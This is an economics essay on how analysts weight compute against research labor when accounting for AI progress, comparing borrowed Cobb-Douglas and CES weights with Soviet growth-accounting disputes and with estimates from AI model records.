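Few AI labs publish accounts, and those cover only a few years. To weight inputs over decades, an analyst can take a factor share from an industry with good statistics and assume that AI research follows a Cobb-Douglas function, so that one year's share can serve as the weight for every year.

A Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and neither ever becomes a hard bottleneck. If chips halve in price relative to wages, a cost-minimizing lab will double its chips per researcher, and its spending shares will stay the same. Constant shares are a strong assumption for an input whose price has fallen as far as computing's has. The Soviet economy, where capital grew much faster than labor for decades, is a well-known test of the Cobb-Douglas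 assumption.

### A weight from research payrolls

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied a borrowed weight to five decades of AI research. They started from US industry accounts for 2017, in which the industry called "scientific research and development services" paid about 80 percent of its value added to employees. (Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms.) With competitive markets and constant returns, labor's exponent is then 0.80 and capital's is the remaining 0.20. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives capital 0.45. They then put computing power in capital's place:

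Y = A·K^0.20·L^0.80

Y measures AI research output, K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of researchers. A good reason to borrow the exponent instead of estimating it by regression is that managers add computing power and researchers when research is going well, so the estimated effect of these inputs can include the effect of good ideas.

To calculate K, Douglas and Verstyuk divided annual US investment in computers and peripheral equipment by the price of a unit of computing speed, which they took from a Wikipedia table. They then added up these purchases year by year and subtracted depreciation. Nearly all the growth in K comes from falling prices, since the dollar investment rose much more slowly than prices fell. For L, they used the number of people employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Both series include many machines and people that have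 nothing to do with AI. This doesn't matter if AI's share of each stayed constant, because a constant share changes output by the same factor every year. The one number they fit for each output measure, the average level of ln A, absorbs that factor.

Papers and patents on AI doubled about every ten years, while computing doubled about every two. With a weight of 0.20, computing alone would account for all of the growth in output, since computing grew 0.35 log points a year and 0.20 × 0.35 is 0.07, which is a doubling every ten years. Any growth in labor, which has a weight of 0.80, would make the predicted growth too fast. If the number of researchers grew by 3 percent a year, labor would add another 0.024 log points and output would double every seven and a half years. Papers and patents did grow more slowly than the model predicts, mostly lying above its predictions in the early decades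 and below them in the last one.

AI benchmark results, by contrast, improved much faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of the best results on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, giving more weight to those that researchers worked on most. The index doubled every two and a half to three years.

The reported R², the fraction of a series' variation that the model accounts for, is 0.93 for patents, 0.88 for papers, 0.79 for computer chess ratings and 0.73 for the benchmark index. For two narrower benchmarks, in language modeling and image classification, it is 0.71 and 0.66. These values make the model's fit look better than it is. If an output grew at a perfectly steady rate and the model predicted half that rate, R² would still be 0.75 after the analyst fitted the average level. The fits do rule out a weight near one, which would have papers doubling every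 two years, but they are weak evidence for 0.20 over, say, 0.10 or 0.30.

The model also assumes that A has no long-run trend, so all long-run growth must come from the inputs. If the weight on computing were the economy-wide 0.45 and the number of researchers grew 3 percent a year, predicted output growth would rise by 0.25 × 0.32, or 0.08 log points a year. This increase alone is larger than the entire growth rate of papers and patents, and research productivity would have had to fall for fifty years to account for the difference.

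Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt that AI's share of computing stayed constant. As a rough indicator, they use the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, as a share of US investment in computer equipment, which rose from 3 percent in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. At a weight of 0.20, this sixfold rise adds only 0.03 log points a year, while the benchmark index was growing by about 0.25. The correction would be much larger if it were based on the compute used to train record-setting models, which by one estimate doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If the total compute for AI research had grown that fast, a weight of 0.20 would make output double every two and a half years, which matches the index but worsens the fit to papers. The compute in the largest training runs can also grow faster than the total, because labs can concentrate more of their chips on a single run.

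Douglas and Verstyuk consider 0.20 an upper bound, because their method attributes everything except payroll to capital, even energy. The research industry's capital includes laboratories and other buildings as well as computers. But for an AI lab, 0.20 is more likely to be too low. MiniMax's disclosed spending gives labor a share of about 25 percent, whereas a capital share of 0.20 implies 80 percent. Most firms in the research services industry don't train large models, so their payrolls are a poor guide to labs that do.

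Using value added creates a further problem for labs that rent their chips. National accountants treat rented computing as a purchase from another firm and subtract it from revenue when they calculate value added. If a lab earned $100 million, paid $75 million for cloud computing and paid its staff $25 million, its value added would be $25 million, all of it staff pay, and the payroll method would give compute a weight of zero.

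Douglas and Verstyuk also note that 0.20 is close to the exponents relating compute to model performance in training experiments, which mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.15. This is weak evidence, and they acknowledge that the two numbers describe different relations. The training exponents also depend on the scale used to measure performance, as elasticities of capability always do, and they vary by task. One study of game-playing systems found an exponent as high as 0.6.

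### All the weight on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go to the opposite limit and give research labor a weight of zero. They wanted to know how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. Their main model has a training stage and a research stage:

H = F(A·T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

H is METR's time horizon at 50 percent success, T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. As before, λ allows for duplicated work, while β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at (λ/β)·g(E), and with inputs growing as fast as they do now, it gets halfway there within months. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

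g(H) = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Better algorithms still account for part of the progress in this model, but only because labs had more chips to find them with. The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

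Whitfill and colleagues say they left labor out of their model for simplicity and because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck. In their data for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, both research compute and the time horizon grew at close to constant rates. Staff grew too, so we can't tell from this data which input lengthened the time horizon.

They also checked γ using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms. A single slope of log time horizon on log compute explained 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95 percent after adjusting for models that had too much or too little data for their size. This is decent evidence for a constant weight in the training stage, although it comes from only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. It doesn't test whether researchers matter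 in the research stage.

The estimated γ is about 0.45, half the 0.9 obtained by converting from ECI. Using the lower value, Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 1.27 log points a year, or 3.5-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 3.61. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, an elasticity of 0.9 would leave roughly no progress attributable to algorithms.

The forecasts depend heavily on these choices. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay is seven years at 80 percent reliability. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows, which fit the two model families slightly better. That version raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

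A constant weight on compute is hard to reconcile with a later result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR's updated figures, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. For compute alone to explain this, its growth rate would have had to rise by about half. Otherwise, the weight changed or something besides compute sped up.

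In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labor through a Cobb-Douglas function. If ω is labor's weight in the research stage, the growth of the time horizon becomes

g(H) = γ·[g(T) + (λ/β)·((1 − ω)·g(E) + ω·g(L))]

They set ω to 0.67 and λ/β to 0.95, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and assume that staff grow 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves while staff keep growing, time-horizon growth falls by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the main model. If staff growth also slows, because the same investors pay for both, the reduction moves back towards 50 percent.

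Moving two-thirds of the research weight to labor changes the result little, because compute still has its full effect through the training stage and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year is slow compared with that of chips. With compute growing fourfold a year, the formula gives a cut of 43 percent. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to recent experience at the leading labs, the cut is 38 percent.

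The effect on algorithmic progress is much larger. With fourfold compute growth and 1.6-fold staff growth, halving compute growth slows algorithmic progress by 30 percent, compared with 50 percent under compute-only weighting. The wrong research weights may be acceptable for forecasting the time horizon, but not for explaining where better algorithms come from.

### How a CES weight drifts

Both exercises keep their weights constant while the inputs change enormously. Computing that doubles every two years grows 34-million-fold in five decades, and Douglas and Verstyuk use a share from 2017 for the whole period. If the elasticity of substitution differs even slightly from one, that share could be far off at the start of the period.

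The CES function shows by how much. Let experimental compute E and research labor L be the inputs to research effort, with the parameter a setting compute's relative importance. Dividing compute's output elasticity by labor's then gives

ε(E)/ε(L) = [a/(1 − a)]·(E/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The two weights sum to one, so a compute weight of 0.75 makes this ratio 3. When compute per researcher rises by a factor of m, the ratio changes by a factor of m^((σ − 1)/σ).

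The last column gives the rise in research effort if compute per researcher rises 1,000-fold, the number of researchers stays the same, and compute's weight starts at 0.50.

| σ | Odds multiply by | Weight, from 0.50 | Weight, from 0.75 | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.052 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 4.5-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 32-fold |
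| 2 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 266-fold |

An analyst who assumes Cobb-Douglas will report the 32-fold rise in research effort whatever the true elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, research effort only doubled, and the analyst will conclude that research productivity fell by a factor of 16 when it didn't change. If σ is 2, the analyst will credit research productivity with an eightfold gain that came from chips.

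The parameter a can move too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the compute in question runs AI systems that do research tasks, and compute's weight also depends on s, the share of tasks those systems can perform. The odds are

[s/(1 − s)]^(1/σ)·(X/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where X is the amount of AI research labor that the compute supplies. More AI labor per human researcher lowers compute's weight when σ is below one, but automating more tasks raises it. At the paper's baseline σ of 0.61, a rise in the automated share from one half to three-quarters multiplies the odds by 6. AI labor per researcher would have to grow about 17-fold to cancel that. So even a correct σ isn't enough to update an old weight if AI systems have taken over new parts of the work in the meantime.

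### Borrowing an elasticity from manufacturing

Some analysts have also borrowed σ, since the drift depends on it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that if the elasticity in AI research is similar, a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold, because AI labor would multiply while compute stayed fixed.

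With σ below one, the CES function puts a ceiling on research effort when compute can't grow. If both inputs are measured relative to today, a is compute's current weight, and research effort can rise by at most a factor of a^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, even as labor goes to infinity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to Epoch AI, takes a to be 0.5 and rounds ρ to −0.4, which gives a maximum of about six times today's pace of software progress. With σ at exactly 0.7, the maximum is about five.

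The ceiling is very sensitive to σ near one. With a still at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 for a σ of 0.5, 32 for 0.83, and 1,024 for 0.91. It is also sensitive to the weight, which neither side of the dispute measured. At a σ of 0.7, the budget-based weight of 0.75 on compute gives a ceiling of 2, while Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.20 gives 43. Someone who borrowed σ from manufacturing could therefore predict almost no acceleration or a very large one, depending on which weight they used.

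Epoch AI also notes that experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other areas of software, which suggests that experiments matter. It adds that researchers have automated much of their programming over the years without dramatically accelerating science. Epoch AI admits that all this evidence is of low quality. It knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research and uses estimates from manufacturing as a starting point.

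Forethought gives several reasons why manufacturing is a bad industry to borrow from. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They capture the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, so the input assumed to be fixed effectively grows.

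Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities of substitution. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that this is because firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. AI researchers working at high speed might need very little time to do so. Forethought settles on a σ between roughly 0.83 and 1, partly because it rejects maximum speeds below 10 as implausible and doubts those below 30. A reader who finds such ceilings believable has less reason to accept the range.

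The growth in compute per researcher is a better argument against a σ of 0.7. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by something like eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest. The number of people working on frontier AI has grown by perhaps three or four, so compute per researcher is up by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. With σ at 0.7, this divides the ratio of compute's weight to labor's by between 50 and 140. If the weights were equal in 2012, compute's weight today would be 1 or 2 percent. Extra chips would then hardly help research, which is hard to believe when labs spend most of their research budgets on them. If the weights are equal today, compute's weight in 2012 was 98 or 99 percent, and hiring more researchers then would have achieved almost nothing, which is also hard to believe.

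Chips became far cheaper relative to researchers, so labs would have bought more of them per person at any σ above zero. But that doesn't make 0.7 plausible, because if σ is below one, compute's share of the budget should have shrunk as chips got cheaper. A cost-minimizing lab's budget shares equal the weights, so its ratio of compute spending to labor spending would have fallen by the same factor of 50 to 140 as the odds. Labs' current budgets don't look like the result of such a fall. Better tools may also have made each researcher more productive, which would slow the growth of compute per unit of effective labor, but they would have had to make researchers at least 10,000 times as productive to cancel that growth entirely.

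A stronger answer is that raw compute is the wrong input. Small experiments may not reveal what will work in a large model, in which case a lab needs experiments of, say, one percent of the size of its biggest training run. The number of these it can run is

N = 100 × (total compute)/(compute of the largest training run)

The largest runs have grown at least as fast as labs' total compute, so N has probably stayed flat or fallen over the past decade. If N stayed flat while effective labor grew tenfold, the weight on experiments would rise from 0.50 to 0.73 with a σ of 0.7. Both inputs would still be useful, and labs would have to keep buying chips just to keep N from falling. A weight of 0.73 is close to compute's share of the Chinese labs' budgets, but the starting value of 0.50 is an assumption.

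Forethought doubts this version too. It says the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly over ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute. This is a fair point against treating N as a hard limit, but growth in research staff could have made up for the drop in large experiments, as it would under any σ above zero.

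Growth accounting results depend on whether we measure experimental input in chips or in N, the number of near-frontier experiments, even if σ remains unsettled. Suppose a lab triples its researchers, its experimental chips and the size of its largest training run in a year. If we count chips, research effort triples whatever the weights. If we count near-frontier experiments, N does not grow, and with a weight of 0.73 on experiments, research effort rises by only 0.27 × 1.10, or 0.30 log points. If algorithmic efficiency also triples that year, each log point of progress takes one log point of research effort by the first measure and about a quarter of one by the second.

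The history since 2012 is strong evidence against a σ of 0.7 between raw compute and people, but it doesn't settle whether large experiments and people are complements. Analysts still borrow values from outside AI. The baseline of 0.61 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* comes from a model of the wider economy, and the paper notes that similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labor. The alternative is to estimate σ from AI labs' own records. Whitfill and Wu (2025) did this for four labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

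## What Soviet growth accounting showed about assumed weights

Western economists had to assume weights for the Soviet Union because capital there had no market return, although official statistics recorded output, machines and workers. The state owned the factories and mostly gave enterprises their buildings and machines for free. Enterprises paid nothing for the use of capital until a reform in 1965, and after that they paid a rate that officials set. Planners also fixed the prices of goods, so a factory's profit depended on their decisions and was a poor measure of what its machines had added.

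Abram Bergson, an American economist who reconstructed much of the Soviet national accounts, estimated capital's weight by assuming a rate of return. He multiplied the capital stock by that rate and added depreciation to get an imputed income for capital, then used that income's share of all income as the weight. The result depends heavily on the rate. For example, if wages are 100 billion rubles a year and the capital stock is 200 billion, of which 3 percent wears out annually, a return of 8 percent gives capital a weight of 0.18 and a return of 20 percent gives it 0.32. In the 1950s Soviet capital grew 9.5 percent a year, labor 1.2 percent and output 5.7 percent, so the residual would be 3.0 percent with the lower rate and 1.9 percent with the higher one.

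Other analysts used constant factor shares similar to those in Western economies. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) reprints growth rates for the whole economy compiled by the economist Gur Ofer. The residual in these figures implies a weight on capital of about a third. The last column of the table below gives the weight on capital that would produce a residual of 1 percent in every period, ignoring the small contribution of land. All other figures are percentages per year.

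| Period | Output | Labor | Capital | Residual | Capital weight for a 1 percent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.16 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 | 0.07 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

With a constant weight on capital, Soviet productivity stopped growing around 1970 and then fell. If capital's weight instead drops from 0.42 to 0.05, productivity grew steadily for 35 years and the economy slowed because extra capital became less useful. A CES function can produce such a drop, since capital grew much faster than labor. An elasticity of substitution of about 0.4 matches the first and last weights but fits poorly in between, because it would already have cut capital's weight to about 0.20 in the 1960s and raised the residual for that decade to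 2.2 percent.

### Weitzman's regression

In *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution* (1970), Martin Weitzman fitted a CES function to annual figures for Soviet industry in the 1950s and 1960s. He assumed that technology improved at a constant rate and estimated the elasticity of substitution by regression. His estimate was 0.403, with a capital parameter of 0.639.

*Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications* (Hocke, Kyn and Wagener, 1976), whose data for 1951–70 are almost identical to Weitzman's, gives growth rates that show how much slowdown this elasticity can explain. Industrial capital grew 9.6 percent a year and labor 3.3 percent, so capital per worker more than tripled. If capital's weight began at 0.64, this elasticity implies that it ended at about 0.23. The two inputs' combined contribution to annual growth would have fallen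 from 7.4 percentage points to 4.8, even though neither input grew more slowly and technology improved as fast as before.

Specialists had calculated a falling residual with Cobb-Douglas weights and blamed the fall on central planning, weak incentives to innovate and managers who hoarded inputs. In Weitzman's calculation the residual did not fall, so there was no technological failure to explain. Allen put Weitzman's parameters into a simple growth model, together with historical investment rates and population. The model reproduced the fast growth under Stalin and the later slowdown, and its figure for output per person in 1989 was within 10 percent of the actual one.

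The choice of production function mattered less for the United States. *CES and Related Production Functions* repeats a calculation by Richard Nelson for 1947–60, when American capital grew only about 3 percent a year faster than the labor force. Changing the elasticity of substitution from 1 to one-half altered predicted growth by about 0.01 percentage points a year.

### The case for a low elasticity weakens

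Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, extended the argument to the whole Soviet economy and to 1987. They concluded that capital's marginal product fell while productivity grew at a constant rate. Capital had also outgrown output in Japan and South Korea, so they attributed the Soviet decline to an unusually low elasticity of substitution. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, lists their estimates, based on CIA data, as 0.37 for the elasticity and between 1.09 and 1.16 percent a year for productivity growth in each of the four decades.

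*The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) showed that those steady growth rates came partly from a mistake. Easterly and Fischer had meant to let productivity grow at a different rate in each decade. But their equation applied each decade's rate to all the years since the start of the data, so any change in the rate also made the level of productivity jump. If productivity growth had slowed from 2 to 1 percent after ten years, the equation would have implied an immediate drop in output of about 10 percent. Actual output had no such jumps, so the regression could fit it only with nearly equal rates.

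Correcting the equation raised the estimated elasticity to 0.75 and made the standard errors much larger. In the corrected estimates, productivity growth fell from 2.9 percent in the 1950s to 1.35, 0.61 and finally −0.14 percent. According to Simon's summary in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare held that technical progress was slowing but that the data provide almost no information about the elasticity or capital's share. In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism but said that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. According to Saul, productivity growth also declined strongly in that model, so it no longer supports the original claim of constant productivity growth.

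The choice of data matters about as much as Beare's correction. When Saul replaced the CIA's output and labor series with those of the Conference Board, a business research group, the elasticity rose from 0.37 to 0.69. The capital parameter is even less reliable, because it depends on the units of capital and labor. Easterly and Fischer's value was 0.96. When Saul measured both inputs relative to a common starting point, the value fell to 0.77, but the elasticity did not change.

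### Why the data fit both explanations

Hocke and colleagues had already stated the underlying problem in 1976. A slowdown in output, they wrote, can usually be explained "equally well" by slowing technical change or by a low elasticity of substitution. An approximation to the CES function shows why. Measure K and L relative to a base year in which capital's weight is w. Then, near that year,

ln F ≈ w·ln K + (1 − w)·ln L − ½·w(1 − w)·(1/σ − 1)·[ln(K/L)]²

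The first two terms are Cobb-Douglas. If capital per worker grows at a steady rate g, then ln(K/L) equals g·t and the last term is a constant times t². A Cobb-Douglas function also has a t² term if its productivity growth falls by the same amount every year. With w at 0.5, σ at 0.4 and capital per worker growing 6.3 percent a year, that annual fall would be 0.15 percentage points. Hocke and colleagues fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to data from ten branches of industry and found productivity growth falling by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year.

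Only departures from steady growth could distinguish the two explanations, and Soviet planning produced few of them. In Hocke and colleagues' twenty annual observations, the logarithms of capital and labor were each correlated with time at 0.998 or higher, so small changes in the data greatly changed the estimates. When they measured labor by the number of employees, their CES regression gave an elasticity of substitution of 0.17 and technical progress of 4.3 percent a year, and capital's weight fell from 0.61 in 1951 to 0.004 in 1970. When they used hours worked, the elasticity was 0.56, technical progress was 1.3 percent a year, and capital's weight fell from 0.87 to 0.68. Both regressions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in output.

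It was even unclear whether productivity growth was slowing or speeding up. The branch data showed a slowdown, but in a Cobb-Douglas function fitted to the totals for all industry, technical progress rose from about −3 percent a year to about 2 percent. Hocke and colleagues concluded that an analyst with no independent idea of capital's weight can learn only which weights go with which residuals. A weight of about a third went with technical progress of 3 percent or slightly more, and a weight between 0.45 and 0.6 went with 1.2 to 2 percent.

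Weitzman ran into the same difficulty when he returned to Soviet industry in *Technology Transfer to the USSR* (1979). The paper was mainly about whether imported Western machines were more productive than Soviet ones, but he had to estimate new production functions for 1960–75. A Cobb-Douglas function with a changing rate of progress and a CES function with a constant rate fit the data about equally well. The CES estimate of the elasticity of substitution for all industry was 100, with a standard error of 5,770. When he allowed the rate of progress to vary as well, the estimate was 0.78 with a standard error of 2.7, which is compatible with almost any value.

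An elasticity of 100 is absurd, but the approximation suggests where it came from. With σ above one, the squared term becomes positive and resembles accelerating productivity. Weitzman's annual figures do show an acceleration if capital gets a weight of one-third, with the residual rising from close to zero in the first five years to nearly 2 percent a year in the last five. He put its average over the whole period at 1.13 percent. Capital grew more than six percentage points a year faster than labor, so raising capital's weight to a little over one-half would have reduced that average to zero.

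### Wasted capital looks like low substitution

Allen rejects the elasticity of 0.4 for a different reason. A regression recovers a production function only if firms choose their inputs efficiently, but from the 1960s Soviet planners spent huge sums on modernizing obsolete plants and extracting minerals in Siberia, with little gain in output. In iron and steel, capital grew 55 percent between 1975 and 1985, while employment grew 9 percent and output 10 percent. In a regression, such figures look like evidence that machines can't replace workers. Allen thinks they are evidence of bad investment, because Japanese steelmakers had raised productivity by building large new mills, and Soviet productivity also rose while planners built such mills.

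The comparison with Japan as a whole supports him but can't prove him right. Both countries were investing more than a third of output by 1989. Japan's output per person was lower than the Soviet Union's in 1950 but two and a half times as high by 1989. A low elasticity could account for the difference only if something made substitution harder in the Soviet Union, and central planning alone doesn't seem enough to cause that. Nintil, a blog, describes estimates by Robert Whitesell in which the elasticity was about one in Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary, and only the Soviet Union was different.

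Recent work has not settled the matter. Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity versus elasticity*, found both an elasticity of about 0.25 and declining productivity growth, and considers it reasonable to blame both for the slowdown. Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, separates the efficiency of labor from that of capital and attributes the slowdown to capital, above all to buildings. He hypothesizes that labor shortages and poor investment policy left many buildings unfinished and idle. This is close to Allen's view, but a low elasticity would also produce a shortage of workers to use new capital. Harrison (1998) attributes the slowdown through the 1960s to the end of postwar recovery, and sees no clear break in productivity until the 1970s. If so, neither side needed a production function to explain the early slowdown.

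### Chips and researchers

Experimental compute has grown faster than research staff since 2012, much as Soviet capital grew faster than labor. If chips and researchers are complements, a constant weight on compute can therefore produce the same false slowdown in productivity. Twenty annual observations were too few to tell a false slowdown from a real one in Soviet industry, and AI labs have shorter records. Whitfill and colleagues' series for OpenAI covers 2018 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at a nearly constant rate in that period.

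Allen's objection also applies to AI labs. A chip that sits idle because a job failed still counts as experimental compute, just as a half-built factory counted as Soviet capital. If waste rises as a lab expands, a regression will underestimate how well chips can replace people.

Soviet output was measured in rubles, so a fall in annual growth from 5.7 to 2.0 percent had a definite meaning, even though official price indexes understated inflation. AI capability has no such unit. Unless analysts measure output as algorithmic efficiency, their choice of scale can by itself create or remove the slowdown they want a CES function to explain.

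Compute per AI researcher has also grown far more than Soviet capital per worker did, rising 10,000-fold or more since 2012, compared with about ninefold between 1950 and 1985. With an elasticity of 0.4, a ninefold rise divides the ratio of capital's weight to labor's by about 27, and a 10,000-fold rise divides it by a million. Assuming the wrong elasticity therefore causes much larger errors in AI, but a badly wrong one is also easier to detect. Soviet data were consistent with both 0.4 and 1. In AI, even 0.7 is already hard to reconcile with what labs buy, at least if raw chips are the input. Soviet specialists could not check an elasticity against purchases in this way, because no Soviet enterprise chose between machines and workers at prices that reflected what each was worth.

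## Production functions estimated from records of models and labs

Some analysts estimate the weights from records of past models and labs instead of assuming them. They can regress models' performance on the compute and staff used to build them, which gives output elasticities directly. They can also look at how labs changed their mix of chips and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. This second method gives only the elasticity of substitution, σ, but it doesn't require a measure of capability.

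### Weights from computer-vision papers

Computer vision has better records than most of AI, because researchers reported scores on the same few tests for a decade. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated the compute used for each model from its paper. Each model either sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes or found objects in pictures from the MS COCO collection.

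Human capital was harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, are low for young researchers however good they are. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. They made the network compress everything it used about a paper's authors into a single number, which became the measure of human capital. On papers the network had not seen, this number predicted more than 55 percent of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as common indicators did.

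The output is the improvement over the models that other papers of the time used as baselines:

g = ln(P/P₀) + ln[(1 − P₀)/(1 − P)]

P is the new model's accuracy and P₀ the baseline's. A rise from 75 to 80 percent counts as 0.29, of which 0.22 comes from the smaller error rate. The regression is

ln g_i = (θ − 1)·ln A_t + γ·ln S_i + β·ln C_i + controls + u_i

where S is the team's human capital, C is compute and A_t is the knowledge available to everyone in year t. Nobody can observe A_t, so the regression gives each year its own constant. It therefore compares a paper only with others from the same year.

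| Task | Models | Compute, β | Human capital, γ | Compute's weight, β/(β + γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | 0.31 |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | 0.41 |
| Both together | 136 | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | 0.34 |

With a time trend added, compute's weight ranges from 0.29 to 0.44 across the tasks. Capital's share in most American science and engineering is lower, at below 0.20, while compute's share of recent lab budgets is much higher. The pooled elasticities sum to 0.42, so doubling both inputs makes the improvement about a third larger.

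Compute's weight depends on γ as well as on the compute elasticity, which looks precise. Moving the pooled γ by one standard error in either direction changes the weight to 0.43 or 0.28. The estimates hardly changed when Besiroglu and colleagues dropped a few papers at a time, in up to a million combinations, or grouped papers into periods of 6 or 18 months instead of years.

A more serious problem is that human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the output scale doesn't affect the relative weights, but changing an input's scale does. Squaring the human-capital number would keep every team in the same order, but it would halve γ to 0.139 and raise compute's weight from 0.34 to 0.51. Random error in the number would also tend to push γ toward zero and make compute look more important than it is.

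The compute figure covers only the published model, not the failed trials behind it. A team that trains an old design with ten times the compute may get a better score without any new idea, and the regression counts that gain as research output. The estimate of 0.34 therefore mixes compute's effect on training with its effect on research, and I would be wary of using it as the weight on experimental compute.

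Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether σ is one by adding the squared logarithm of the ratio of human capital to compute. In Soviet data, this term could not be separated from slowing productivity. But AI papers from the same year differ widely in compute, so the comparison here does not depend on a time trend. Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around one. However, the squared term uses the same arbitrary human-capital scale, so the result is weaker evidence for Cobb-Douglas than the tight cluster suggests.

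### Language models and training compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied only the training stage. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they regressed the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on the base-10 logarithm of its training compute. The regression included a separate constant for each release period and for each major developer.

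A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79 (standard error 0.19). The period constant rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods. Dividing this rise by the compute coefficient gives an algorithmic efficiency gain of 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5-fold.

The compute coefficient changes a lot with the sample. It is 0.89 for the 122 models from major developers, 1.10 for the smaller half of those and 0.47 for the larger half. Applying the same conversion to each regression's period constant gives shared algorithmic progress of 2.2-fold, 1.7-fold and 51-fold, respectively. The first two estimates are statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

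The choice of coefficient also affects how much of the progress at the frontier compute explains. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, training compute rose about 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5. With a coefficient of 0.79, compute accounts for 2.9, more than the whole gain. With the larger models' coefficient of 0.47, it accounts for 1.7, or roughly 70 percent. The compute figures for many proprietary models are outside estimates, although Mertens and colleagues found similar patterns when they excluded those models.

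This regression has no separate weight for data. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text), so a larger dataset appears only as more compute. The effect of better data is included in the developers' constants, along with engineering skill and anything else that differs between companies.

### An experiment with an uncertain compute weight

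In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Ali Merali randomly assigned more than 500 professionals to use one of 13 language models, or no model, and timed their work. Faster workers therefore could not choose the better models. He split an annual gain of 0.083 into 0.048 from compute and a residual of 0.035, using two separate regressions of the logarithm of task time.

In the regression on the model's release date, each month of progress cut task time by 0.0069 log points, or 0.083 a year. In the regression on training compute, a tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 0.0608 log points. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period, or 0.785 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which implies a cut of 0.048 log points a year from compute growth (0.785 × 0.0608).

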